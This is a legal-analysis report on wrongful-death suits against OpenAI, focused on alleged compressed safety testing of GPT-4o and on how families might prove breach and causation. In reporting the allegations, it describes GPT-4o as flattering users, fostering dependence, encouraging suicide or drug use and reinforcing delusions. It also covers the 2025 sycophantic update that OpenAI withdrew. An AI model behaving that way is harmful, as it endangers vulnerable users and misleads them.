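# Wrongful-Death Suits over Shortened Safety Testing at AI Labs: Proving Breach and Causation

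## The lawsuits and the legal rules they depend on

Since August 2025, families in the United States have sued OpenAI over deaths that they blame on conversations with its chatbot, ChatGPT. Most of the suits concern GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in May 2024. The families mainly allege that the model flattered users, encouraged them to depend on it, and kept talking when it should have stopped. Many also allege that OpenAI cut the model's safety testing to far less than the planned time so that it could launch ahead of Google.

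In this report, compressed testing means pre-release safety testing that a company cuts well below the planned time to meet a launch date. It gives a family a definite accusation to make, but it is hard to sue over. The family has to find out which tests the company dropped and persuade a jury that a careful company would have run them. They also have to show that those tests would probably have prevented their relative's death.

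### Raine v. OpenAI

The earliest of these suits began with the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, which Matthew and Maria Raine filed in San Francisco Superior Court on August 26, 2025, and later amended. Their son Adam had died by suicide on April 11, 2025, at age 16. He had used ChatGPT regularly since September 2024, at first for schoolwork.

In the *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers, Jay Edelson and colleagues, bring seven causes of action, or separate legal grounds for relief. The first two allege a defect in ChatGPT's design and a failure to warn of its dangers, both under strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. The third and fourth make the same allegations in negligence, which does require that proof. The fifth rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, under which a court can order a business to change its practices or return money but cannot award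 damages for a death. The sixth is a wrongful-death claim and the seventh is a survival action. Both are ways of suing over a death, but they cover different people's losses.

Plaintiffs across the litigation now allege that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing on GPT-4o into one week. They say it did this to beat Google to market, over the objections of its own safety staff.

This allegation also shapes the list of defendants in the Raines' case. They are suing three OpenAI companies (the nonprofit parent, the subsidiary that built and sold ChatGPT, and the one that owns the technology) and the chief executive, Sam Altman, whom they accuse of speeding up the launch and bypassing safety protocols. They are also suing twenty "John Does", placeholders for defendants they cannot yet name. Ten are OpenAI staff who allegedly authorized "compressed safety testing in violation of established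 protocols" or overrode advice to delay. The other ten are investors who allegedly pressed for a faster launch, knowing it would mean less testing. In its first response in court, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

### The later suits

On November 6, 2025, two organizations that specialize in suing technology companies, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project (now Tech Justice Law), filed seven suits in California state courts. Four of the suits concern suicides, and the plaintiffs in all seven allege that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings (Fortune, 2025). *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, gives the ages of the dead: Amaurie Lacey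 was 17, Zane Shamblin 23, Joshua Enneking 26 and Joe Ceccanti 48. The plaintiffs in the other three suits are suing over harm to themselves. One of them, Jacob Irwin, had what his lawyers at Tech Justice Law call a psychological break.

The four death suits from November also allege negligence per se, under which a defendant's violation of a safety statute can stand in for proof of carelessness. The families cite the California statute against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. A family that won on that ground would not need to prove anything about OpenAI's test schedule.

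Two more suits followed in December 2025, both over a murder-suicide in Greenwich, Connecticut. On August 5, 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had spent hundreds of hours talking to GPT-4o, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in San Francisco Superior Court, and Fortune (2025) quoted its complaint. Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court in the same city. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* describes her case. To prove causation, the bank has to link OpenAI's conduct to a user's killing of someone else, while Lyons has to link it to the user's own death.

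More suits followed in 2026. In May, the parents of Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an accidental overdose, alleged that GPT-4o had acted as a "drug coach", according to Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026). Two complaints filed in June contain the fullest versions of the testing allegation: Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), which concerns a death, and Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026).

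*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists four more suits filed in San Francisco on October 14: Gates, Works, Hill and Habib. The last concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that ChatGPT drove them into psychosis, from which they are recovering (Tech Justice Law, 2026). Later in October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over a schedule that ChatGPT allegedly drew up for reducing her medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

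The plaintiffs do not all say the same thing about testing:

| Suit | Filed | Allegation about testing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | August 2025 | Staff authorized compressed testing against established protocols and overrode advice to delay | *First Amended Complaint* |
| Seven suits by the two organizations | November 2025 | OpenAI released GPT-4o prematurely, despite internal warnings | Fortune |
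| First County Bank (Adams) | December 2025 | Months of testing became one week, over the safety team's objections, to beat Google by one day | Fortune |
| Lyons (Soelberg) | December 2025 | OpenAI "rushed through or ignored" its internal safety protocols | Courthouse News |
| Carrier | June 2026 | Months of testing became one week after Altman personally overruled the safety team | Tech Justice Law |
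| Lines | June 2026 | The same as in Carrier, in nearly the same words | Tech Justice Law |
| Habib, Hill and Works | October 2026 | The lawyers' announcement attacks the safeguards and the decision to release, with no mention of shortened testing | Tech Justice Law |

The differences in wording affect how the allegations can be proved or answered. OpenAI's calendars and emails can prove or disprove an allegation that months of testing became a week. "Prematurely" is much vaguer, and the company can answer it by describing the tests it did run. Repeating an allegation in several complaints does not strengthen it. A complaint is an accusation, not evidence, and Carrier and Lines share whole sentences because the same lawyers wrote them.

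Mathias Habib died almost two years after OpenAI launched GPT-4o and about eight months after it introduced GPT-5, so an allegation about testing in the spring of 2024 does not automatically apply to his case.

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI, on October 14, 2026. Bernard and Hendrix write that the states accuse the company, among other things, of hurrying from one release to the next with insufficient safety testing. But the states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, and they can make that case without showing that more testing would have saved anyone.

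In the OpenAI suits, Google appears as the rival whose launch OpenAI wanted to beat, but it is a defendant in an older line of cases over Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play characters. That line began in October 2024 with Garcia v. Character Technologies, much of which a federal judge in Florida let go forward in 2025. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge treated the chatbot as a product because the mother who sued blamed specific design features for her son's suicide. Her own lawyers at Tech Justice Law say Google stayed in the case because she had sufficiently alleged that it gave Character.AI significant help and knew of the dangers. Neither account mentions a shortened test period, so Garcia does little for the testing theory. It does help the OpenAI families argue that a chatbot's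 design can be defective, though a California court need not follow it even on that point.

### Where the cases stand in December 2026

California has a procedure, under the Judicial Council, the policy-making body of the state's courts, for placing similar civil cases from different counties before one judge. On November 14, 2025, the lawyers behind the seven November suits asked to have them coordinated with Raine. Judge Stephen Murphy agreed on February 3, 2026, in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). The order covered twelve cases, since First County Bank's suit and three newer ones (DeCruise, Jacquez and Gray) had joined the original eight. Together they are called the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431 (JCCP 5431).

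OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and First County Bank, who had their own lawyers, opposed it. The order also paused all twelve cases until a coordination judge took over. During the pause, the parties could not file motions about the exchange of evidence or continue arguing over whether the complaints were legally sufficient. The group has since grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) in The San Francisco Focal, a small local outlet.

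Coordination suits the testing claim better than most other claims. The cases remain separate, each with its own plaintiff and damages, but most of them concern OpenAI's decision to release GPT-4o to the public in May 2024. The plaintiffs can gather the evidence about that decision once and use it in every GPT-4o case. In their petition, they stressed that all eight original cases involved the same defendants and the same version of the product, and alleged a lack of reasonable safety testing. They cannot share the evidence on causation in the same way, because each user had different conversations and a different history.

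Lyons is proceeding separately in federal court. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the case under the Colorado River doctrine, which allows a federal court in exceptional circumstances to defer to a state case that will settle the same dispute. He refused on April 13, 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he found "substantial doubt" that the state proceedings would resolve everything in the federal case. Whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing of Adams is a different question from whether it contributed to Soelberg's suicide. The failure-to-warn claims also depend on which risks OpenAI knew about, and it may have known about one risk but not the other.

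Seeborg decided only which courthouse would hear the case and when. He did not decide whether Lyons has a valid claim or whether OpenAI tested GPT-4o properly, although some coverage makes the ruling sound like a win on the merits. His distinction between the two risks still matters for the testing theory, because a test of how a model handles suicidal users may reveal nothing about how it handles a user who believes that his family is plotting against him. Each estate may therefore have to point to different missing tests.

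Searches of court and press reports up to early December 2026 found no trial date, settlement or verdict in any of the OpenAI cases, and no ruling on a demurrer (California's motion to dismiss a claim as legally insufficient even if its facts are true). So far as public reports show, no court has yet ruled on the testing theory. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* still described the families as finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

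### The elements of negligence and the burden of proof

The testing allegation fits most naturally into negligence, where a plaintiff must prove four elements: duty, breach, causation and harm.

Duty is the defendant's legal obligation to take care. Under section 1714 of California's Civil Code, people and companies are generally responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, though courts make exceptions for policy reasons. OpenAI has already disputed duty in a Florida suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

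Breach is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken. In practice, the plaintiff names an untaken precaution, a specific step that the defendant should have taken but did not. Here that could be more weeks of testing, or a particular test that the company would have run in those weeks. The jury must judge the release decision by what the company knew or should have known at the time, so a user's later death does not prove that the decision was careless.

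Causation has two parts. Cause in fact requires that the harm would probably not have happened without the breach, or that the breach was a substantial factor in it. Scope of liability, also called proximate cause, limits which harms a defendant must pay for, even among those its breach helped cause. Scope of liability matters in these cases because another human act, a suicide or a killing, usually comes between the company's conduct and the death.

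Harm is the easy element when someone has died, although the parties can still fight over how much money the loss calls for.

The family must prove each element by a preponderance of the evidence, which means the jury must think it more than 50 percent likely to be true. The jury applies this standard to each element separately, so a family can meet its burden even when the elements are unlikely to all be true. Suppose jurors think it 60 percent likely that a company was careless and, independently, 60 percent likely that the carelessness led to the death. The chance that both are true is only 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent, yet the family has met its burden on both elements. But a family with overwhelming evidence of carelessness still loses if jurors think cause in fact only 45 percent likely.

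On a demurrer, the judge does none of this weighing and assumes that the facts in the complaint are true. If Judge Schulman let a testing claim past that stage, the ruling would mean that cutting months of testing to a week could be negligent, but the families would still have to prove that OpenAI made that cut.

### Wrongful-death claims and survival actions

The Raines sue "individually and as successors-in-interest" to their son, and the two halves of that phrase correspond to two different claims.

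Relatives who sue as individuals bring a wrongful-death claim, which covers their own losses from a death caused by another's wrongful act. State law decides which relatives may sue. In California, they can recover the financial support the deceased would have given them and the value of lost love, companionship and guidance, but nothing for grief itself.

As successors, they bring a survival action, which is a claim the dead person could have brought and the estate continues. It covers the person's losses between injury and death, such as medical bills. Since 2022, whether it also covers pain and suffering has depended on the filing date under a temporary California provision, so a lawyer has to check the current text. These sums can be small when death comes soon after the injury.

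Punitive damages are often the larger stake in a survival action, and California generally does not allow them on a wrongful-death claim. The estate must show malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence to get them, which is a higher standard than "more likely than not." An ordinary misjudgment about how long to test would not meet that standard, but evidence that executives knew the testing was inadequate and overruled the people who told them so might. This is one reason for plaintiffs to plead Altman's personal role in such detail.

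Both claims depend on an underlying wrong, such as negligence or a defective product, and fail if the family cannot prove one. The plaintiffs in the Soelberg and Adams cases are an administrator and a bank because they represent the two estates. Soelberg and Adams died in Connecticut and Mathias Habib died in Lebanon, so a California court may also have to decide which jurisdiction's law governs parts of these claims.

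### A hypothetical lab

The complaints refer to "months" of testing but give no week-by-week schedule, so any calculation about breach or causation needs invented figures. Suppose a lab planned 12 weeks of safety testing for a new model, ran one week, and released the model to meet a launch date. A user later died, and the family is suing the lab for negligence.

The untaken precaution is the other 11 weeks of testing, about 92 percent of the planned time. That percentage is not the probability of anything the family has to prove. The lab may have planned more time than it needed, or assigned so many more people that they finished much of the planned testing in one week. It may also have run the tests most relevant to this user first and dropped weeks set aside for other dangers, such as help with weapons. Or the missing weeks may have included the one long-conversation test that would have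 exposed the fault. To find out which of these happened, the family needs the test plan and the records of what the lab ran and what it found.

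## Establishing what testing was planned, done and cut

In paragraphs 96 to 105 of the *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines allege that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that Altman moved the launch up to May 13 after learning that spring that Google would present its new Gemini model on May 14. They say this left one week for months of planned testing. According to the complaint, safety staff asked for more time for red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses, and Altman personally overruled them. The family also blames the rush for faults in the first Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

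The Raines did not witness any of this. Their lawyers claim personal knowledge only of the family's own acts and plead the rest "upon information and belief." That is normal at this stage because OpenAI holds the records, but each allegation is only as strong as its source, and some sources are much better than others.

### Tracing the allegations

Most of the material comes from one Washington Post article, published in July 2024 and reprinted in the Sun Journal. The Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to speed through a new testing protocol to meet a May launch date. The reporters relied on four anonymous sources: three people familiar with the matter and a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests new models for catastrophic risks.

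The one-week figure has the best support. The preparedness representative told the Post that his team did its evaluations in one week and that the timing had been "squeezed." He was describing his own team's work, so this is close to a first-hand admission. The Raines' lawyers quote "squeezed" and his remark that this was not the best way to do it, but they leave out his view that a week was enough to complete the tests.

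The evidence for "months" is weaker. The lawyers attribute it to unnamed "reports", and the Post's article gives no figure for how long the tests should have taken. Without that figure, nobody can calculate how much testing OpenAI cut.

The personal accusation against Altman has no stated source. The Post reported that OpenAI's leaders set the launch date and that testers finished in a week despite employees' complaints. It did not report that Altman refused a request for more red teaming, or that Google's event was the reason for the date. The representative said that top executives fully supported the preparedness team. His comment does not disprove the allegation, because a team can have executives' support and still be refused more time. But the family will need a witness or a document to prove it.

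The complaint also quotes a person who said OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. The lawyers call this person an OpenAI employee, but the Post identified the speaker only as one of its three sources. The speaker's use of "we" does suggest an insider.

Three former employees appear by name, and none of them is quoted on how long OpenAI tested GPT-4o:

- Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the long-term risks of advanced AI, resigned days after the launch. He wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He can testify to the company's priorities, but his quoted words do not describe the GPT-4o tests.
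- Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left the day after the launch. The lawyers present this as part of an exodus that the rush triggered. According to the Post, however, he had been absent from the company since Altman's return as chief executive in November 2023.
- William Saunders, a research engineer, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet shipping dates. The lawyers place his remarks after the launch, which is when he made them, but he had resigned in February 2024. He could testify about earlier releases, not about what happened that May.

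The Model Spec allegation is easier to check in one respect, because OpenAI published the document on May 8, 2024, five days before the launch. According to the Raines, the rules required ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm, but also to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users what they meant. The family offers no source for its claim that a lack of time caused this conflict. Elsewhere in the complaint, they allege that OpenAI deliberately dropped an older rule of outright refusal to keep users engaged. California allows plaintiffs to plead inconsistent theories, but these two would weaken each other before a jury, because with extra weeks OpenAI might have caught an oversight but would not have changed a policy it wanted.

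The Raines' wording has since appeared outside the families' suits. When they first sued, the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT pulled teen into a ‘dark and hopeless place’* quoted their claim that the earlier date "made proper safety testing impossible." Florida's attorney general used almost the same phrase when suing OpenAI in June 2026, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. In the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), the state says it has investigated the matters it alleges but claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements.

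The Raines refer to months of *planned* evaluation, which Florida changed to the months of testing *required*. A calendar can establish how much testing OpenAI planned, but how much GPT-4o required is a matter of judgment, and experts will disagree about it.

At trial, the Post's article would be hearsay if the family offered it to prove that what its sources said was true. The family would need to call the speakers as witnesses, or show that the preparedness representative had authority to speak for OpenAI, so that his words count as the company's own. California's shield law usually lets reporters refuse to name a source, but the family may not need reporters to identify him. The representative said he negotiated with OpenAI's chief technology officer over the GPT-4o tests in April 2024, and few people can fit that description.

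### OpenAI's account

Since the story first appeared, OpenAI has denied cutting corners. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, told the Post that the launch had been stressful for staff but that the company had done "extensive internal and external" tests. It had also held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

The preparedness representative gave a more detailed defense. Seeing that time would be short, he went in April to company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. They agreed that if the final model produced alarming results, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that his team had already tested. A few weeks before the launch, the team began rehearsing the evaluations. It spent hundreds of thousands of dollars booking human evaluators in several cities so that testing could start as soon as the model was ready.

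This is good evidence that the team prepared for a short test period instead of skipping tests. It also helps the families because, as the representative described it, a bad result would have changed which version OpenAI launched, but not the launch date. The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group, a new internal board that reviews the risk scores and advises leaders, that it would have limited time to analyze the results.

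OpenAI's formal answer in the Raine case gives much less detail. The answer, filed in November 2025, is a general denial, which in California disputes every allegation at once without a reply to each, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*. The company added that GPT-4o passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. Public accounts of the filing do not describe those tests or their pass mark. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) discusses Adam Raine's chat history and the company's handling of sensitive evidence, but not how long the company tested the model. But OpenAI relies on the mental health testing as a defense, which makes it hard for the company to argue that the records of that testing are irrelevant.

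The fullest public account is OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report that the company published on August 8, almost three months after the launch. The model was tested by more than 100 outside red teamers, who came from 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages. They worked in four phases between early March and late June 2024, with 10 people in the first, 30 in the second and 65 in each of the last two. Their fields included psychology, healthcare and child safety. They tested for risks including self-harm, violence, misinformation, privacy and the model seeming human.

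Together, the sources give this timeline:

| Date in 2024 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | Outside red teamers start work on early versions | OpenAI |
| April | Company leaders agree to the preparedness team's fallback plan | Sun Journal |
| A few weeks before launch | The preparedness team rehearses its evaluations | Sun Journal |
| Before testing of the model began | OpenAI invites staff to the launch party | Sun Journal |
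| One week, exact dates not public | The preparedness team runs its evaluations | Sun Journal |
| May 8 | OpenAI publishes the first Model Spec | *First Amended Complaint* |
| May 13 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o, a day before Google's event | *First Amended Complaint* |
| Late June | The four phases of outside red teaming end | OpenAI |
| August 8 | OpenAI publishes the system card | OpenAI |

If the dates in the card are right, outside testing had been under way for about ten weeks when GPT-4o launched. That is hard to reconcile with a claim that OpenAI reduced *all* its safety testing to one week. OpenAI also writes that it ran preparedness evaluations throughout development, with "a final sweep" before launch. The week that the Post reported may have been that final sweep, in which case both sides could be telling the truth about different parts of the testing.

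The families can question the timing of the testing described in the card. Red teaming continued for about six weeks after the launch, and OpenAI does not say when each phase began or ended, so a reader cannot tell whether the 65 people in the third phase had finished by May 13. OpenAI would probably answer that the May launch covered only text output and that the later work concerned voice features it had not yet released widely. The fourth phase gives that answer some support, since it tested voice conversations in the ChatGPT phone app.

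However, the card is mainly about speech. OpenAI deals with the ordinary written product largely in a footnote, where it reports that it evaluated text and images and found no risks beyond those it had described for earlier models. Adam Raine typed his messages and uploaded photographs, so the important records for his family are those of the evaluations mentioned in that footnote.

### The risks that the squeezed team tested

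The preparedness team assessed catastrophic risks, which OpenAI defined as incidents that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. For GPT-4o, it tested cybersecurity, help with biological and similar weapons, persuasion, and the model's ability to act on its own. The families are suing over suicide and delusion, so the best-documented cut in testing may have been unrelated to the deaths.

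The tests had little to do with conversations with suicidal teenagers. The cybersecurity test gave GPT-4o 172 hacking puzzles. The biology test measured whether the model helped experts and novices answer questions about creating a biological threat. The autonomy test checked whether the model could carry out steps such as setting up a copy of an AI model on rented computers. Another month of any of these tests would probably not have revealed how GPT-4o responds to a suicidal user.

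Persuasion comes closest, and was the only category that OpenAI rated above low risk, with the text model crossing narrowly into medium. But the researchers measured whether the model's articles and chatbots changed people's opinions on political topics, not whether it would strengthen a user's belief that life is pointless or that relatives are plotting against him.

The Raines also point out in paragraph 99 of the *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI's preparedness rules required specialists with advanced training and third-party auditors to evaluate high-risk systems. But OpenAI classed GPT-4o as only medium risk overall, so this may not have applied. Two outside groups, METR and Apollo Research, examined the model after the text launch, but they looked at autonomy and scheming, not at distressed users.

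The families can reasonably reply that the preparedness representative could speak only for his own team, while the launch date applied to everybody. If the date left a team with executive support and a large budget short of time, it may have done the same to the people who tested for self-harm. The Raines' allegation about refused red teaming is broad enough to cover them. That the self-harm testers lost time is still an inference. The Post mentioned a separate, older OpenAI division that worked on more concrete harms such as bias and misinformation, but did not report whether it lost any time.

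The system card gives the inference some support. During early testing, OpenAI noticed users talking to the model as if they had formed a bond with it. One wrote, "This is our last day together." The company said these cases appeared harmless but showed a need to study how such effects develop over longer periods. It also recognized that a model that remembers personal details could create "over-reliance and dependence." The card shows that OpenAI was aware of the general problem by August 2024 at the latest and had found the first signs during testing. It does not show that anyone had scheduled a longer study before the launch and then canceled it.

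OpenAI can point out that self-harm was on the red teamers' list and that three of the four phases included multi-turn tests, which cover a whole conversation rather than a single question and answer. The Raines infer from a later OpenAI document that the company scored GPT-4o's safety almost entirely on single prompts. They could both be right if people explored long conversations informally while the scored tests used short ones. OpenAI's position is weaker on delusion, because the card's list of topics does not mention it by name. The Soelberg and Adams estates may therefore find it easier to show that a relevant test was missing, but harder to show that a shorter schedule was the reason.

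Suppose the hypothetical lab, which planned 12 weeks of testing and ran one, had assigned nine weeks to catastrophic risks and three to conversations with distressed users, and spent its one week on catastrophic risks. The lab cut 11 weeks, but only the three weeks on distressed users could have helped this family. If a separate team had already completed the distressed-user tests, none of the 11 weeks cut would be relevant.

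### Shorter testing in 2025 and 2026

After GPT-4o, OpenAI told the Post that it would allow more time for testing in future. A later report raises doubts about whether it did. Before the company released o3, a model designed for step-by-step reasoning, in April 2025, Windows Central reported that some testers might get less than a week for safety checks. That estimate depended on speculation about the release date, so it is little more than a lead for discovery. Plaintiffs could follow it up by asking OpenAI's witnesses how long the company tested each major model before and after GPT-4o.

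OpenAI also changed its written rules in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the new version of its preparedness rules no longer covered persuasion. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but criticized the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose. The change matters to people who used later models, because a company can shorten its testing by requiring fewer tests as well as by allowing fewer days. It cannot show what OpenAI did in May 2024.

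In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users complained that it had become absurdly flattering. This was the best-documented testing failure of the year, and it did not depend on the length of the testing schedule. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI had told its testers to look at tone and style but gave them no specific instructions about flattery. Some felt the model was slightly "off." OpenAI launched it anyway because users had liked it in trials, then withdrew it a few days later. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that OpenAI had substantially reduced its safety workforce in the year before the update.

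This episode helps a plaintiff because OpenAI released the model despite a warning from its own testers, which is the kind of conduct the Raines allege took place in 2024. But running the same tests for longer might still have missed the flattery, because nobody had designed a test for it. The update also came out on April 25, two weeks after Adam Raine died, so it cannot have contributed to his death.

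Iowa, one of eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026, brought a separate claim over how the company tests autonomous agents, as Bernard and Hendrix note. Two months earlier, OpenAI had delayed the release of its Astra model while it strengthened its security, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The delay shows that the company can move a launch date when it considers a risk serious enough, but not how long it now spends on tests of suicidal or delusional conversations.

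These accounts are nearly all about OpenAI. They contain no before-and-after test schedules for Google, Anthropic or any other lab, so they cannot establish that testing has become shorter across the industry. To argue that, a plaintiff will need schedules from several companies, and competitors will resist handing them over.

### The records to obtain

The public evidence supports only the finding that one team finished one set of evaluations in one week, under pressure and despite some employees' complaints. A family needs OpenAI's internal records to prove more.

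| Record | What it could show for the family | What it could show for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Every version of the test plan, with dates and the risks each test covered | OpenAI had scheduled weeks of self-harm tests and dropped them | The plan was always short, or the cuts affected only other risks |
| Calendars and messages about the launch date | Altman moved the date because of Google | OpenAI had chosen May for other reasons |
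| Launch approvals and the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Who approved the release, and how little time they had | The reviewers saw the results and had no objection |
| Written objections and the replies to them | Staff warned about this danger and executives overruled them | The objections concerned weapons, workload or voice features |
| Instructions to red teamers, and their reports | Nobody tested long conversations, or testers reported failures in them | Testers covered self-harm thoroughly before May 13 |
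| Scores and transcripts for each version tested | OpenAI knew of failures before launch | GPT-4o passed, as the company claims |
| Drafts of the Model Spec, with comments | Staff saw the contradictions and ran out of time | The authors chose the wording after full discussion |
| Reviews written after the launch | The team identified tests it should have run | The team wanted a calmer process but found no missed risk |

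A family should ask for the test plan first, because the other records are hard to interpret without it. They should request the version that existed before the launch date moved. OpenAI may have fully met the schedule in a later plan, because that schedule had already been shortened. If the company never wrote a plan that called for months of testing, the allegation in paragraph 97 is wrong as it stands, and the family would have to argue that a careful company would have planned more testing.

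Staff objections deserve the closest reading, especially those that describe a specific risk. An email asking for two more weeks because the model gives dangerous answers late in long conversations identifies a risk, a test and a person who knew, while a request for "more time" proves only that there was pressure. The Raines could also use the more specific email to work out whom to name in place of the "John Doe" employees they are suing.

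People outside OpenAI may already have some of this material. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena that Tom's Hardware (2026) describes as broad enough to cover both business practices and safety risks. Families can ask OpenAI for copies of whatever it gives the states. The outside red teamers may have kept notes, and a private confidentiality agreement does not excuse them from answering a subpoena. Personal papers can matter too. Florida's complaint draws on diary entries by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman that became evidence in Elon Musk's case against the company.

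OpenAI will probably withhold its lawyers' advice as privileged and ask the court to keep test methods confidential. It may also prefer to rely on the system card, a summary it published in August 2024 that is weaker evidence than the test logs from that spring. Under section 412 of California's Evidence Code, jurors should distrust weaker evidence from a party that could have produced stronger evidence.

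## Choosing a legal claim for inadequate testing

Even if the records show that the hypothetical lab skipped 11 of its 12 planned weeks of testing, the family still needs a claim that courts recognize, and inadequate testing is seldom one. Skipping a test does not injure anyone by itself, since a model can turn out safe or dangerous however much the lab tests it. Most courts therefore treat poor testing as evidence that a company designed its product badly or gave too little warning, not as a separate wrong.

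### The duty to test

Much of the language that plaintiffs quote about testing comes from *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), an asbestos case. Clarence Borel installed insulation from 1936 to 1969 and died of mesothelioma, a cancer, before trial. The manufacturers had never tested how their products affected the workers who used them. Judge Wisdom wrote that a manufacturer must have the knowledge of an expert and has a duty to test its product. Its research must be "commensurate with the dangers involved", and it cannot wait for others to warn of those dangers.

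Borel's widow, however, recovered $79,436, less earlier settlements, under strict liability, because the manufacturers had given no adequate warning. Borel had also claimed negligence, alleging four careless acts that included failure to test. The jury found four of the six remaining manufacturers negligent, but it also found that Borel had been careless about his own safety, which defeated that claim. The duty to test still helped establish what the manufacturers should have known and warned about.

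A 1945 survey of Navy shipyards, part of the evidence in Borel, found only three cases of asbestosis among insulation workers and called the work relatively safe. But 95 percent of those workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes ten to twenty years or more to appear. Families in the ChatGPT cases can make a similar criticism of single-question tests if GPT-4o's danger develops over months of conversation.

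In *Kociemba v. GD Searle & Co* (1989), heard in federal district court in Minnesota, Esther Kociemba claimed that Searle's contraceptive device had made her infertile. The jury cleared Searle of negligent design and manufacture but found that it had negligently failed to warn and to test. It awarded her $1.75 million in compensatory damages and $7 million in punitive damages.

Searle argued afterward that failure to test was not a separate claim, and the judge agreed. He reasoned that manufacturers have to test so that they can find dangers and then either change the product or warn about them. If the design, manufacture and warnings are all adequate, the failure to test has hurt nobody. He therefore called the duty to test a "subpart of the other three duties", in a passage quoted by Bexis (2007), a defense-side blogger on drug and device litigation.

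California took the same position in a case about silicone breast implants. Mildred Valentine received her implants in 1975, and doctors diagnosed her with lupus, an autoimmune disease, about a year later. The first jury rejected her strict-liability and fraud claims but could not agree on whether negligence had caused her illness. A second jury cleared the manufacturer of negligent design and manufacture but voted nine to three that it had been negligent in testing or inspection. Only eight jurors thought this negligence had caused her harm, one short of the nine needed for a verdict.

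The trial judge entered judgment for the manufacturer anyway, and the appeals court affirmed. Valentine's lawyers argued that long-term tests would have revealed otherwise unknowable dangers. Justice Reardon answered in *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare Corp.* (1999) that liability based on the unknown result of a test nobody ran would be "beyond the pale of any California tort doctrine". *Valentine* is a published decision of the state appeals court that covers San Francisco, so Judge Schulman must follow it unless he finds a conflicting appellate decision.

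Not every court agrees. Bexis (2010) quotes a Pennsylvania court that declined to follow an older federal ruling, *Hoffman*, which had let a jury find a drug company's testing inadequate. A citation in the later litigation over the heartburn drug Zantac contrasts *Kociemba* with the view that Texas law allows an independent claim for negligent failure to test. That could matter to the family of Zane Shamblin, who died in Texas, if a California judge applied Texas law to their case.

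The families can distinguish *Valentine* on its facts. Valentine's juries had rejected her other product theories or deadlocked on them, and more than 30 studies had found no significant link between implants and diseases like hers. The families allege that GPT-4o was defective and that the defect killed someone. They should plead the missing tests as part of a design or warning claim, which *Valentine* allows.

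### Negligent design

The Raines' third cause of action is negligent design, and the testing allegation fits well under it. In *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, a dispute over HIV drugs, Justice Groban (2026) explained that a plaintiff suing a manufacturer for negligent design must still prove that its carelessness produced a defective product. The family must therefore prove a defect in GPT-4o, a lack of reasonable care in designing it, and a causal link to the death. Judging reasonable care involves weighing the likelihood and gravity of the harm against the burden of preventing it.

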